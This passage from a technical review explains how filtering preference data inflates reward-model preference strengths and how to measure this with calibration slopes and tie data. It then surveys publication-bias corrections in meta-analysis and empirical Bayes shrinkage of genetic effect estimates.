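The balance between these effects probably differs between datasets. If a judge's scores are noisy, many of its close calls will be wrong and dropping them should improve direction, which would fit the results of Pang and colleagues. If the labels on close pairs are mostly right, the model can learn distinctions from them that it can't learn from easy pairs, which would fit the results of Qi and colleagues. Neither explanation depends on strength, which neither team tested.

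Benchmarks that check only which response gets the higher reward also barely detect inflation. Doubling every reward gap leaves accuracy unchanged, and a developer who tunes β and the learning rate separately for each dataset may offset a uniform exaggeration without knowing it. These settings can affect results more than the filter does. When Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates, win rates differed by 5 to 10 points, several times the effect of the rating threshold.

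### An experiment that would separate the effects

The study by Liu, Pan and colleagues used training sets of equal size, and the one by Zhang and colleagues used human votes on unfiltered pairs. An experiment with both features would measure inflation much more directly. The simplest version would be to train one reward model on a filtered set and another on a random set of the same size, then compare their predicted probabilities with human votes on new pairs, including votes that a filter would normally remove.

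A third training set would help to explain any difference. Suppose the filter keeps pairs on which three annotators agree. The researcher could train on

- random pairs, each labeled by one vote;
- unanimous pairs, labeled by the unanimous choice;
- the same unanimous pairs, each labeled by a new vote from a fourth person.

The unanimous pairs with new labels have the same prompts and responses as the filtered set, but their new labels weren't used to select them. Any difference between their results and those for random pairs therefore comes from the mix of pairs, while any difference from the results for the original unanimous labels comes from the labels. For pairs with a 60:40 preference and independent voters, the derivations predict a strength of 0.41 for random pairs, 1.22 for unanimous pairs with their original labels, and 0.41 for unanimous pairs with new labels.

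MultiPref already has four votes on each of about 10,000 pairs, so a researcher could select pairs using three of the votes and use the fourth as the new label. Testing the reward model would take fewer votes. A model that has learned a strength of 1.22 predicts that 77% of people prefer A, and about 60 fresh votes on such pairs would usually be enough to show that the true figure is nearer 60%. A practical test would need more because real pairs vary in strength and the model's errors vary with them, but 500 held-out pairs with four votes each would probably be plenty for an effect of this size.

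The comparison between old and new labels on the unanimous pairs would still combine two effects, because requiring unanimity removes careless mistakes as well as minority tastes. Running the experiment separately on questions with checkable answers and on matters of style would help separate them. On the checkable questions, the researcher could count how many dissenting votes were wrong. All the reward models would need the same number of training steps and several runs each, since one run isn't enough to tell the effect of a filter from ordinary variation in training.

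## When does the exaggeration do harm, and how can it be measured?

An exaggeration that multiplies every preference strength by the same number k is fairly harmless. It leaves best-of-n choices unchanged, and a developer can cancel its effect on reinforcement learning by adjusting the drift penalty β. Exaggeration does harm mainly when it is larger for some comparisons than for others.

### Uniform exaggeration

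For a given prompt, write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of response y and π(y) for the trained model's. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Now define π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

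β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π\*(y)).

Only the last sum depends on π, and it is another divergence, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. The best attainable model is therefore the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β). Since the rewards enter only through r/β, multiplying them by k has the same effect as dividing β by k, and multiplying β by k restores the original result. The same correction works for DPO, where β scales the implicit reward.

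Developers who tune β separately for each dataset will probably make this correction without knowing k. Reusing a β that worked with differently filtered data is riskier. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.05 with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. If a unanimity rule had tripled the strengths, the same setting would act like a β of 0.017, and the model could drift much further than intended.

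Some algorithms remove the scale of the rewards automatically. Group relative policy optimization, in its original form, subtracts the average reward of the responses sampled for a prompt and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all those rewards by k doesn't change the result.

A uniform exaggeration still matters if the developer adds the reward to something with a fixed scale, such as a length penalty or the score of a separate safety model. It also misleads anyone who reads the predicted probabilities as the share of people who would agree. Some selection rules have no single k because they exaggerate some strengths more than others. Dropping ties at θ = 3 raises small strengths by 50% but a strength of 2.20 by only 38%, so no value of β corrects both exactly.

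### Uneven exaggeration

Suppose the reward is the sum of a term for factual accuracy and a term for style. An accurate answer has a true advantage of 1.0 over a wrong one in the same style, so 73% of people prefer it. A polished answer has a true advantage of 0.5 over a plain one with the same facts, so 62% prefer it. A developer labels each factual pair with a single vote but keeps a style pair only if three annotators agree, which triples the estimated style advantage.

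| Comparison | True strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate over wrong, same style | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Polished over plain, same facts | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accurate and plain over wrong and polished | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row, 62% of people prefer the accurate answer, but the reward model predicts that 62% prefer the wrong one. Best-of-n sampling will pick the wrong answer, and reinforcement learning will favor it at every value of β. If the developer had applied the unanimity rule to both kinds of pairs, the strengths would have been 3.0 and 1.5, and the reward model would have scored the accurate answer higher.

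More generally, suppose the filters multiply the accuracy advantage by k₁ and the style advantage by k₂. When one response is more accurate and the other has better style, the reward model prefers the wrong one if the true style advantage is smaller than the true accuracy advantage but larger than k₁/k₂ times it. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 3, this happens whenever the style advantage is between a third of the accuracy advantage and all of it.

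Testing the two sources separately would not reveal the problem, because the reward model correctly ranks every pair whose responses differ only in accuracy or only in style. The example is also close to a worst case. If the training data contained many unfiltered pairs in which accuracy and style conflict, the votes on those pairs would bring the two contributions closer to the right balance.

Developers often merge datasets that other teams filtered by different rules, which can unintentionally make the exaggeration uneven. A single rule can also affect topics unequally if weak ratings are more common in some topics than others, as they were for the multilingual prompts in HelpSteer3.

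### Surface features

Annotators may slightly prefer features that have little to do with quality, such as lists or technical vocabulary, and a filter exaggerates this preference like any other. If 55% of people prefer a bulleted list to the same content in prose, the strength of the preference is 0.2. Keeping only comparisons on which all three annotators agree raises it to 0.6, as if 65% preferred the list.

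Reinforcement learning passes the reward model's exaggerated preference on to the language model. When 1/β is small, the formula for π\* implies that the average amount of a feature in the model's responses changes by about 1/β times the covariance between the feature and the reward, measured over the starting model's responses. Tripling the feature's weight in the reward triples that weight's contribution to the change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarize a similar result by Shapira and colleagues for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, in which case collecting more votes would not remove the shift. They have not yet tested this hypothesis.

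There is better evidence that reward models learn surface features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to contain more of one feature, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

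All four reward models in the study learned from a Skywork dataset with modest imbalances. Annotators had chosen the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one in the pair contained it, and the response structured as a list 65.5% of the time when only one was. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' preferences about jargon differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Their preferences matched much more often for lists, which people also liked.

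However, these figures don't measure how much a reward model exaggerates the strength of a preference. A reward model always picks the response with the higher reward, so one that had correctly learned a 54.4% preference for jargon would pick the version with jargon every time if the two were otherwise equal. Bharadwaj and colleagues also did not compare filtered with unfiltered data, so we can't tell from their study how much of the problem comes from selection.

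One way to reduce the biases is to add training pairs in which the rejected response contains more of the unwanted feature. Doing so lowered average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favored these two features more than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected.

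### What tied pairs could teach

Tied pairs should be less likely to overcorrect. Suppose that two responses are equally good but only one contains a list, and that the reward model adds w for a list. The reward gap is then w. If the tie counts as half a win for each response, the loss is

−½ log σ(w) − ½ log σ(−w),

which is lowest at w = 0. Pairs in which the list always loses would instead keep pushing w further below zero. A developer who discards ties may therefore be discarding the examples that would teach the reward model to ignore the list.

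*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied this loss to artificial ties. The researchers paired two existing responses with an unrelated question, so that neither answered it and any remaining difference was irrelevant. They also tried several other ways of making neutral pairs, and every version gave more robust reward models than the same training without neutral pairs. One test measured whether the models still ranked responses correctly after changes such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text. The researchers didn't test ties declared by people.

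Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a mathematical account of why ties help. They study DPO with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and assume that reward gaps are small. The learned weights w then satisfy

M w = (2/β) μ,

where μ is the average difference in features between chosen and rejected responses, and M contains the average products of those differences. A tied pair with a random label adds nothing to μ on average. It does add to M in the direction of any surface feature on which the responses differ, and this shrinks the feature's weight. In the simplest case, if a quarter of the pairs are ties and their mean squared difference in surface features is five times that of ordinary pairs, the surface weights fall to at most 37.5% of their former size.

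Moya and colleagues also argue that without ties, DPO will generally put weight on surface features that are correlated with quality, even with unlimited data. But under their equation, surface features get no weight if strengths are small and votes follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on quality. In that case μ is half of M times the true weights, so the solution is proportional to the true weights. This exception requires the network's features to describe quality completely. They probably don't, and surface features can then stand in for what is missing.

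They trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and building age were irrelevant but correlated with quality in the training data. Ordinary DPO chose correctly 92% of the time when this correlation held and 64% when it was reversed. Training with ties that differed strongly in the irrelevant details kept accuracy at 92% when the correlation held and raised it to 87% when it was reversed.

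Real preference data is harder to work with because nobody knows exactly which responses are equally good. Some ties are also more useful than others, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks them from a fixed pool by how much they are estimated to affect the model's reliance on surface features. Putting back the ties that annotators declared may not be enough, because those ties are also selected on the outcome of the comparison. People who like lists will less often call a list and a paragraph equal, so if annotators share that taste, declared ties may underrepresent the pairs that would correct it.

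### Why accuracy is the wrong test

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models can have nearly the same accuracy but differ in the scale of their rewards. The study trained models on hard labels, which treat the chosen response as certain to win, and on soft labels, which give it a probability below 1. With the Bradley-Terry loss, three ways of assigning soft labels each changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points compared with hard labels, but reduced the average reward gap by 10% to 18%. The study didn't compare predictions with vote frequencies, so it doesn't establish which gaps were closest to people's preferences.

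A test set can also repeat the filter that caused the bias. In the 60:40 example, a reward model trained on unanimous votes of three predicts that 77.1% of people prefer A. If the developer builds the test set with the same unanimity rule, A will win 77.1% of the test pairs, so the reward model will look perfectly calibrated and a model that correctly predicted 60% would look underconfident.

Benchmarks often contain only clear pairs because their makers want undisputed right answers. For RewardBench 2's factuality questions, Malik and colleagues kept a label only if two language models independently agreed on it. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but such pairs can't show how a reward model scores close calls. Users can also filter a benchmark further. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left out RewardBench 2's 102 tie prompts because they did not fit its evaluation setting.

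### Calibration and its slope

A better test collects fresh votes on comparisons that nobody has filtered by outcome. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, a researcher groups the comparisons by predicted probability, finds the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed share of wins in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes each comparison in both orders so that the result doesn't depend on which response comes first. In the 60:40 example, the calibration error on fresh votes would be 17 percentage points. But the measure doesn't show the direction of the errors, so a model that was too cautious could have the same score.

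The calibration slope also gives the direction. The researcher fits

P(A wins) = σ(a + b × predicted strength)

to the fresh votes, with the responses in random order. The intercept a picks up any preference for the response shown first. A slope b of 1 means that the predicted strengths have the right scale on average, and a slope below 1 means that they are exaggerated. If a unanimity rule has tripled every strength, b is 1/3. With predicted strengths of 1.22 in either direction and a true split of 60:40, one vote on each of 500 pairs would give a standard error of about 0.075, easily enough to tell 1/3 from 1.

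Ties can bias this test. In the earlier Rao-Kupper example, where the true strength is 1, the fresh votes would give an estimate of 1.47 if the researcher drops the ties, which could make an exaggerated model look correct. Counting each tie as half a win would give 0.77, which could make a correct model look exaggerated. Asking annotators to choose on every pair avoids the problem only if they follow their slight preferences instead of choosing at random. Otherwise the researcher has to fit a tie model to the test votes.

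Any random error in the rewards lowers the slope, because the largest predicted gaps tend to be the ones that error has widened. If the errors have half the variance of the true strengths, the slope will be around 0.67 with unfiltered training data. A slope below 1 therefore doesn't prove that filtering caused the exaggeration. The effect of a filter is the difference between the slopes of two reward models that differ only in how their data was selected.

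One slope for the whole dataset can also hide uneven exaggeration. In the example with accuracy and style, the slope is 1 on the factual pairs and 1/3 on the style pairs. Fitting one slope to equal numbers of both gives about 0.53. Multiplying every reward by 0.53 would reduce the learned advantages to 0.53 for accuracy and 0.80 for style, so the model would still prefer the polished, wrong answer. Researchers need separate slopes for different topics, data sources and surface features.

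Lin and colleagues separate uniform from uneven changes in another way. They multiply one reward model's scores by a constant so that its average gap on ordinary pairs matches another model's. They then compare how much each model's reward changes when someone edits a response's length, tone or formatting. Scale alone can't explain any difference that remains.

### What calibration studies have measured

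Studies of reward models use "calibration" in several senses. *InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward model calibrated if a response's score matches its rank among other responses to the same prompt. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each of ten prompts and scored them with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. For most prompts the scores deviated from the ranks, by amounts that varied by prompt. This suggests that the meaning of a reward gap depends on the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the gaps are too large compared with people's votes.

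*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors on RewardBench of 26.7% for a baseline language model, 10.6% for a reward model built on it and 5.2% for an improved version. These errors are for predictions of whether a response is bad, normal or good, compared with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. A model with low error on that task may still give wrong probabilities for close pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues use "miscalibration" to mean disagreement with the human majority, which is closer to an error rate.

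Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calibrated open reward models to estimate how divided people would be on four datasets. They estimated that people would be almost evenly split on most pairs in PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, but would have clear preferences on most pairs in Skywork. If this is right, close pairs are common enough in some datasets for selection to matter a lot. But calibrating a model on a filtered dataset's own labels would let the filtering bias the estimates, so clear predictions for such a dataset are weak evidence that people agree.

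Calibration can also change after the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the relation between scores and probabilities differs between types of prompts, such as coding and creative writing, and shifts during reinforcement learning as the language model's responses change. A slope measured on old responses may not apply to new ones, so the fresh votes should be collected on responses from the current model.

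### Gaps between equally good answers

Questions with several equally correct answers provide another test, which doesn't need votes. RewardBench 2 has a "Ties" subset with 102 handwritten prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where red and green are equally correct and many other answers are wrong. Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

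Both parts compare rewards from the same model, so multiplying all of them by k leaves the score unchanged. The subset can therefore detect arbitrary preferences that are large relative to the model's preference for correct answers, but it can't detect a uniform exaggeration. To find that, a researcher would have to check the size of the reward gaps. For example, if the reward for "red" is 1.5 higher than the reward for "green", the model predicts that 82% of people prefer red, which a small survey could check.

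Some reward models with high overall scores do relatively poorly on ties. Three Skywork-Reward-V2 models averaged between 74.7 and 78.4 on the benchmark but scored between 67.4 and 72.9 on ties. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average on the benchmark, 84.1, and scored 81.2 on ties. Heavy filtering might have contributed to the lower ties scores, but an older Skywork model built on the same Llama model as the top scorer got only 74.1 on ties. The two versions differ in much more than their filters, so comparing them doesn't show whether filtering hurts performance on ties.

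Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models from different starting models. With the same combined training data, their best models scored 60.6 on the ties subset when built on Tulu 8B, 76.4 on Llama 8B and 87.6 on Qwen 7B. They didn't vary the selection rule. A researcher who wants to use this subset to study filtering would have to keep the starting model fixed, since changing it can move the score by 27 points.

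## How do meta-analysts correct for missing null results?

A few preference datasets still include the votes that a filter would remove, but meta-analysts, who combine the results of many studies, rarely have the unpublished results. They see the published estimates and standard errors, but they don't know how many other studies exist, what those studies found, or how researchers and journals chose which results to report. They therefore have to infer the selection rule from the published studies.

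### Selection models

A selection model gives each result a probability of publication that depends on its p-value, or equivalently on its z-value, and estimates this probability together with the true effects. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, set out a general version. Each study, published or not, has a true effect θ and produces an estimate x with normal noise of standard deviation σ. The study gets published with probability p(x/σ). Among published studies with true effect θ, the density of x is then

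p(x/σ) × f(x | θ) / E[p | θ],

where f is the density before selection and E[p | θ] is the average publication probability for studies with that true effect. If every publication probability doubles, the factor of two cancels. The published record can therefore reveal only relative probabilities. Journals that accept 80% of significant results and 8% of the rest leave the same pattern as journals that accept 10% and 1%.

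Replications are the most direct way to estimate these relative probabilities. Suppose a team repeats every published study exactly and reports whatever it finds. Without selection, the original and the repeat would be interchangeable, so a significant original with a non-significant repeat would be as common as the reverse. If journals are ten times as likely to publish significant results as non-significant ones, the first pattern will be ten times as common as the second. Andrews and Kasy prove that such asymmetries determine the whole function p, up to scale, without any assumption about how the true effects are distributed.

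When nobody has replicated the studies, Andrews and Kasy use differences in precision. They assume that true effects are the same, on average, in studies with large and small standard errors. The estimates from imprecise studies should then look like those from precise studies with extra noise added. Selection disturbs this pattern because a result near zero is usually non-significant in an imprecise study and so goes missing.

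The two approaches gave similar answers for laboratory experiments in economics and psychology. The table shows how likely a result was to be published, relative to one that was significant at the 5% level.

| Results | Estimated from replications | Estimated from standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, not significant at 5% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Psychology, not significant at 10% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
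| Psychology, significant at 10% but not at 5% | 20.5% | 30.6% |

The economics figures come from only 18 studies, and they overstate how selective journals are because the replication team picked an important significant finding from each paper. The estimates therefore combine the journals' selection with the team's.

Selection was weaker in other fields. In about 1,000 estimates of how minimum wages affect employment, non-significant results were roughly 30% as likely to appear as significant ones showing job losses. Correcting for this roughly halved the average estimated effect, from 0.041 to 0.018. In 22 estimates of how deworming affects children's weight, non-significant results seemed more likely to appear than significant ones, but the estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

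Estimates of how often null results go missing also depend on where the data come from. Van Zwet and colleagues fitted a selection model with a single publication parameter to their collections of research results. In the eight collections assembled for purposes such as meta-analysis, a non-significant result was at least 64% as likely to appear as a significant one. In six broader samples of papers and trial registries, the figure ranged from 8% to 56%. The researchers warn against using these numbers to rank fields, because studies often report several outcomes and nobody knows which one publication depended on.

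### Correcting a single estimate

Once the relative probabilities of publication are known, Andrews and Kasy correct a published estimate by finding the true effect that would make it the median of the published estimates. The corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true effect is. If journals publish every significant result and a tenth of the others, a published z-value of 2.5 becomes about 1.8, while a z-value of 5 hardly changes.

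In the economics experiments, the correction widened or moved many of the confidence intervals. Twelve of the 18 corrected intervals included zero, compared with two of the originals. In psychology, the number of intervals that excluded zero fell from 62 to 28 out of 73. The corrected estimates were fairly close to the replication results in economics and for psychology studies with small original z-values, but less close for psychology studies with large z-values. Andrews and Kasy had used the same replications to estimate the publication probabilities, which makes this comparison a weaker test of the correction.

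They advise against turning the corrected intervals into a new standard for publication, because the stricter threshold would itself call for a new correction.

### Funnel plots and regression

A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its standard error. If no studies are missing, precise studies cluster around the average effect, and imprecise ones scatter more widely but evenly on both sides of it. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the wide end is sparse, and the average estimate rises with the standard error.

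The precision-effect test (PET) fits a straight line to the relationship between studies' effect estimates and their standard errors, giving more weight to precise studies. The line's value at a standard error of zero is the corrected effect. A variant, PEESE, uses the squared standard error instead. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) describes the correction in both methods as setting the coefficient on the standard error or its square to zero.

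Andrews and Kasy show that the line is flat without selection if true effects are unrelated to standard errors. Under that condition, a slope is evidence of selection, but the corrected effect can still be wrong because the exaggeration of a real effect doesn't grow linearly with the standard error. The following example, derived for this comparison, assumes equal numbers of published studies with standard errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and journals that publish only significant positive results.

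| True effect | Weighted average of published estimates | PET | PEESE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

PET gives the correct estimate when there is no effect but corrects too much when there is one. PEESE estimates real effects more accurately but gives a nonzero estimate when there is no effect. Analysts therefore often combine them as PET-PEESE, reporting the PEESE estimate if PET finds a significant effect and the PET estimate otherwise. With few studies, PET may miss a real effect, and the analyst will then report PET's overcorrected estimate.

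The regression can also show a slope when there is no selection. Researchers who expect a small effect may recruit more participants, so precise studies would show smaller effects even if every result were published. The regression can also miss real selection. If true effects average zero and journals favor significant results in either direction, the exaggerated positive and negative estimates cancel and the line stays flat. In the minimum-wage data, the slope was 0.41 with a standard error of 0.37, so the regression didn't detect the selection that the fuller model found.

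### p-curve and trim-and-fill

The p-curve method uses only significant results, so analysts don't have to estimate how many nonsignificant ones are missing. It assumes that any result below p = 0.05 is equally likely to be published, however small its p-value. If the true effect is zero, a fifth of the significant p-values will be below 0.01. With 17% power the share is about a third, and with 80% power it is about three quarters. The analyst looks for the effect size that best reproduces the observed distribution of significant p-values.

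P-curve works well if all the studies share one true effect. If effects vary, it estimates the average effect among studies that reached significance, which is higher than the average among all studies because studies of larger effects reach significance more often. This is an error only if the reader wants the average among all studies.

A harder problem is p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses until one is significant. This tends to produce p-values just below 0.05, which look like the results of weak studies. *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025), a Replication Index blog post, reports simulations in which p-hacking lowered all the methods' estimates by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. A correction designed for missing studies can thus overcorrect when the remaining studies are p-hacked.

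Trim-and-fill assumes that the funnel plot would be symmetric if no studies were missing. It removes the most extreme studies on the crowded side until the plot looks balanced, then estimates the center. It then restores those studies and adds an invented mirror image of each on the sparse side. The procedure assumes that the missing studies had the most extreme results in the unwanted direction. Selection on significance also removes results close to zero, and if most small studies are missing, the center is hard to estimate from the studies that remain.

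Trim-and-fill performs badly when publication bias is present. *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, an R-bloggers post by one of the researchers behind a large simulation of psychology studies, reports that its false positive rate approached 100%. An uncorrected meta-analysis did about as badly.

### How well the corrections work

Simulations are useful for comparing methods because the researcher knows the true effect, but the inventors of a method often design the simulation that tests it. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, tried to avoid this by running many methods on simulated datasets from four earlier studies. With nearly all the methods, a significant corrected effect was almost as likely when there was no true effect as when there was one. A non-significant corrected effect, however, was relatively good evidence that there was no effect.

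The exception was robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA). *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025) explains that it averages over several models of publication bias, including selection models and versions of PET and PEESE, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one. Bartoš helped develop RoBMA, although the simulated datasets came from other teams.

The benchmark also showed that selection models can be unreliable when few or no non-significant results are published. A newer one called p-uniform\* behaved erratically in these cases because it had almost no data to estimate how likely such results were to be published. Among methods with no explicit correction, those that gave less weight to small studies had smaller errors on average.

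Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson tested several corrections on real data in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*. They matched 15 meta-analyses in psychology with large replications of the same effects. Several laboratories had carried out each replication and committed to the analysis in advance, so publication bias couldn't affect the result. Before correction, the meta-analyses gave effects about three times as large as the replications did. The corrected estimates were still considerably larger, and the researchers concluded that the corrections were ineffective.

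Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, object that this conclusion assumes publication bias caused the whole gap. They tested the assumption by excluding every significant result in the expected direction and averaging the rest. This average is the appropriate estimate if journals published non-significant results only very rarely, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how rarely.

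In the 13 meta-analyses where this correction was possible, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations. In 62% of them, the corrected estimate was still larger than the replication result, so publication bias that depends only on significance can't explain the whole gap in those cases. P-hacking or real differences between the experiments might explain some of it.

Lewis and colleagues give an example of the effect of such differences from their own work. Their first attempt to replicate a study of category learning found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, against 1.49 in the original. The effect rose to 0.71 after they removed several small differences in method, such as how varied the examples were. They also found a correlation of 0.72 between effect sizes in the meta-analyses and the replications, so the meta-analyses were fairly good at showing which effects were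 larger, even though they overstated their size.

The comparison with replications therefore doesn't settle how well the corrections work. A corrected estimate could differ from the replication result even if the method removed all the publication bias, or could match it because the method removed too much.

### Modest shrinkage in finance

Publication bias is not large in every field. Financial economists have published hundreds of company characteristics that seem to predict which stocks will earn higher returns. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, review evidence that the average published return is only 10% to 15% too high, even though one might expect many of these predictors to be flukes.

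Their simplest estimate uses t-statistics, which here play the same role as z-values. Suppose that the true signal-to-noise ratios θ have a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and that researchers publish only results with t above 2. The best estimate of θ for a published result is then

(1 − 1/(1 + τ²)) × t.

Of 207 published predictors that Chen and Zimmermann reproduced, 121 had t-statistics of at least 3 and 74 had at least 4. Luck rarely produces values that large, and a τ of about 3 fits them best. With that τ, the formula reduces a published t-statistic by 10%, to 0.9t. If τ were 1, it would cut published results in half.

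Returns after the original studies provide a check that doesn't depend on this model. For 97 predictors, the average return was 26% lower between the end of a study's data and its publication than it was in that data. Chen and Zimmermann treat this as an upper limit on the bias, because some of the drop may come from investors who learned of the findings and traded on them. The limit is imprecise, with a standard error of around 10 percentage points. They also caution that predictors of individual stocks may be an unusually favorable case, since researchers use the same data and standard methods. Attempts to predict the whole stock market's return seem to have much more publication bias.

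Meta-analysts can reliably estimate a small correction for published results even when they know little about the missing ones. Chen (2018), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, found with 95% confidence that published t-statistics for stock predictors were at most 28% too high. But the estimated share of all tested predictors with no real effect ranged from 0% to 70%. Those predictors mostly produce small t-statistics, which researchers seldom publish, so the published record is consistent with very different numbers of them.

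### What Medline can tell us about one result

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) show the same contrast with far more data in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*. They took 326,060 z-values from abstracts in Medline, a medical database where non-significant results are underrepresented, and kept only the 247,447 with an absolute value of at least 2.1. They assume that above this threshold, a result's chance of appearing no longer depends on its size. They then infer which distributions of true signal-to-noise ratios could have produced the retained values, and use those distributions to correct individual results.

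One of their examples is a trial of a treatment to prevent infection with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to common antibiotics. The published hazard ratio was 0.70, so the treatment seemed to cut the infection rate by 30%. The z-value was −2.22. If the trial is a typical result from these abstracts, the corrected z-value is between −1.49 and −1.39, or a reduction of about 20%. An exact repeat would have only a 31% to 33% chance of being significant in the same direction, but the probability that the treatment helps is at least 91%.

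These ranges are narrow partly because the researchers assumed that small true signal-to-noise ratios are more common than large ones. On the same assumption, significant results were 11 to 15 times as likely to appear as non-significant ones. With almost no assumption about the distribution, the range widens to 7 to 18. The share of studies with at least 80% power is also uncertain, ranging from 5% to 21%. Researchers can infer little about results near zero, even from a quarter of a million results above the threshold.

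Discarding non-significant results that are available makes estimates less precise. The researchers also analyzed 23,551 results from the Cochrane database, which appears to have little publication bias. Keeping only the significant results left 6,119 and made the estimates much less precise. A random sample of the same size, which included non-significant results, gave more precise estimates. The loss of precision therefore came partly from having to infer the discarded results, not just from having less data.

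The assumption about results above the threshold could also fail. If researchers calculate 20 z-values and report only the largest, a z-value of 4 is more likely to be reported than one of 2.5, so the shape of the published distribution no longer depends only on the true effects.

### What the methods require

All these methods need many reasonably independent studies. Simply counting estimates can be misleading, since the 1,000 estimates in the minimum-wage data came from just 37 studies. Andrews and Kasy allowed for dependence between estimates from the same study when calculating their standard errors. But their model would still be wrong if researchers published a weak estimate because another in the same paper was strong. Chen, Guan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using one z-value per abstract.

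The methods also require a standard error for each estimate and noise that is close to normal. Andrews and Kasy could use only 73 of the 100 psychology replications because the rest relied on test statistics that don't behave like z-values. If the reported standard errors are too small, the z-values will be too large and the methods will shrink the estimates too little.

Funnel plots, PET and PEESE also depend on differences in precision between studies. If every study has the same standard error, the points on the plot form a single row and no line can separate the true effect from the bias. The version of the selection model that works without replications also can't compare precise studies with imprecise ones. An analyst would then need replications, or would have to rely on the shape of the distribution of significant z-values and accept the assumptions this requires.

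## How do geneticists and empirical Bayes methods shrink inflated estimates?

A genome-wide association study tests about a million gene variants, so a 5% threshold would let through about 50,000 of them by chance. The usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is 5% divided by a million, and the effects that pass it tend to be smaller in replication studies. Unlike meta-analysts, geneticists usually have the estimates that missed the threshold, because a study's summary statistics list an effect and a standard error for every variant. Those estimates show how large effects typically are, and most of the corrections below depend on this.

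### Shrinking toward zero

Write μ for a variant's true effect in standard errors, so that its z-value is μ plus standard normal noise. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the best estimate of μ is

τ² / (1 + τ²) × z,

the same formula that Chen and Zimmermann applied to stock returns. With τ = 1, it halves every estimate, and 17% of estimates would pass an ordinary 5% test. Those estimates average 2.60 in magnitude, while the true effects behind them average 1.30 in the same direction, so halving is exactly right on average.

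Van Zwet and Cator point out that whether an estimate is biased depends on what one holds fixed. If a researcher measures the same effect many times, the raw estimates are right on average and the shrunken ones are too small. But a reader who sees one estimate wants to know the average of the true effects that could have produced it. The raw estimate is larger than that average, while the shrunken one matches it. Van Zwet and Cator also prove that as the significance threshold gets stricter, the average error in the magnitude of the shrunken estimates disappears, while the error in the raw ones grows.

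The formula requires τ, which nobody knows in advance. The James–Stein estimator gets around this by learning the amount of shrinkage from the estimates themselves. With p estimates, it multiplies each one by

1 − (p − 2) / (z₁² + … + z_p²).

If 102 estimates have squares that add up to 200, the factor is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5. Large squares mean that the estimates vary more than noise would explain, so the formula shrinks them less. García Rasines and Young (2022) explain in *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference* that this factor equals τ²/(1 + τ²) on average when the true effects are normal. Estimating the factor from the data adds little error. With 102 effects and τ = 1, the expected total squared error is 102 for the raw estimates, 51 if the researcher knows τ, and 52 with James–Stein.

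Even if the true effects aren't normal, James–Stein has a lower expected total error than the raw estimates whenever there are at least three estimates, but it can make individual estimates worse. A single shrinkage factor suits gene variants badly, because most variants have almost no effect on a trait and a few have effects many standard errors in size. A factor small enough for most variants would badly understate the few large effects.

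### Tweedie's formula

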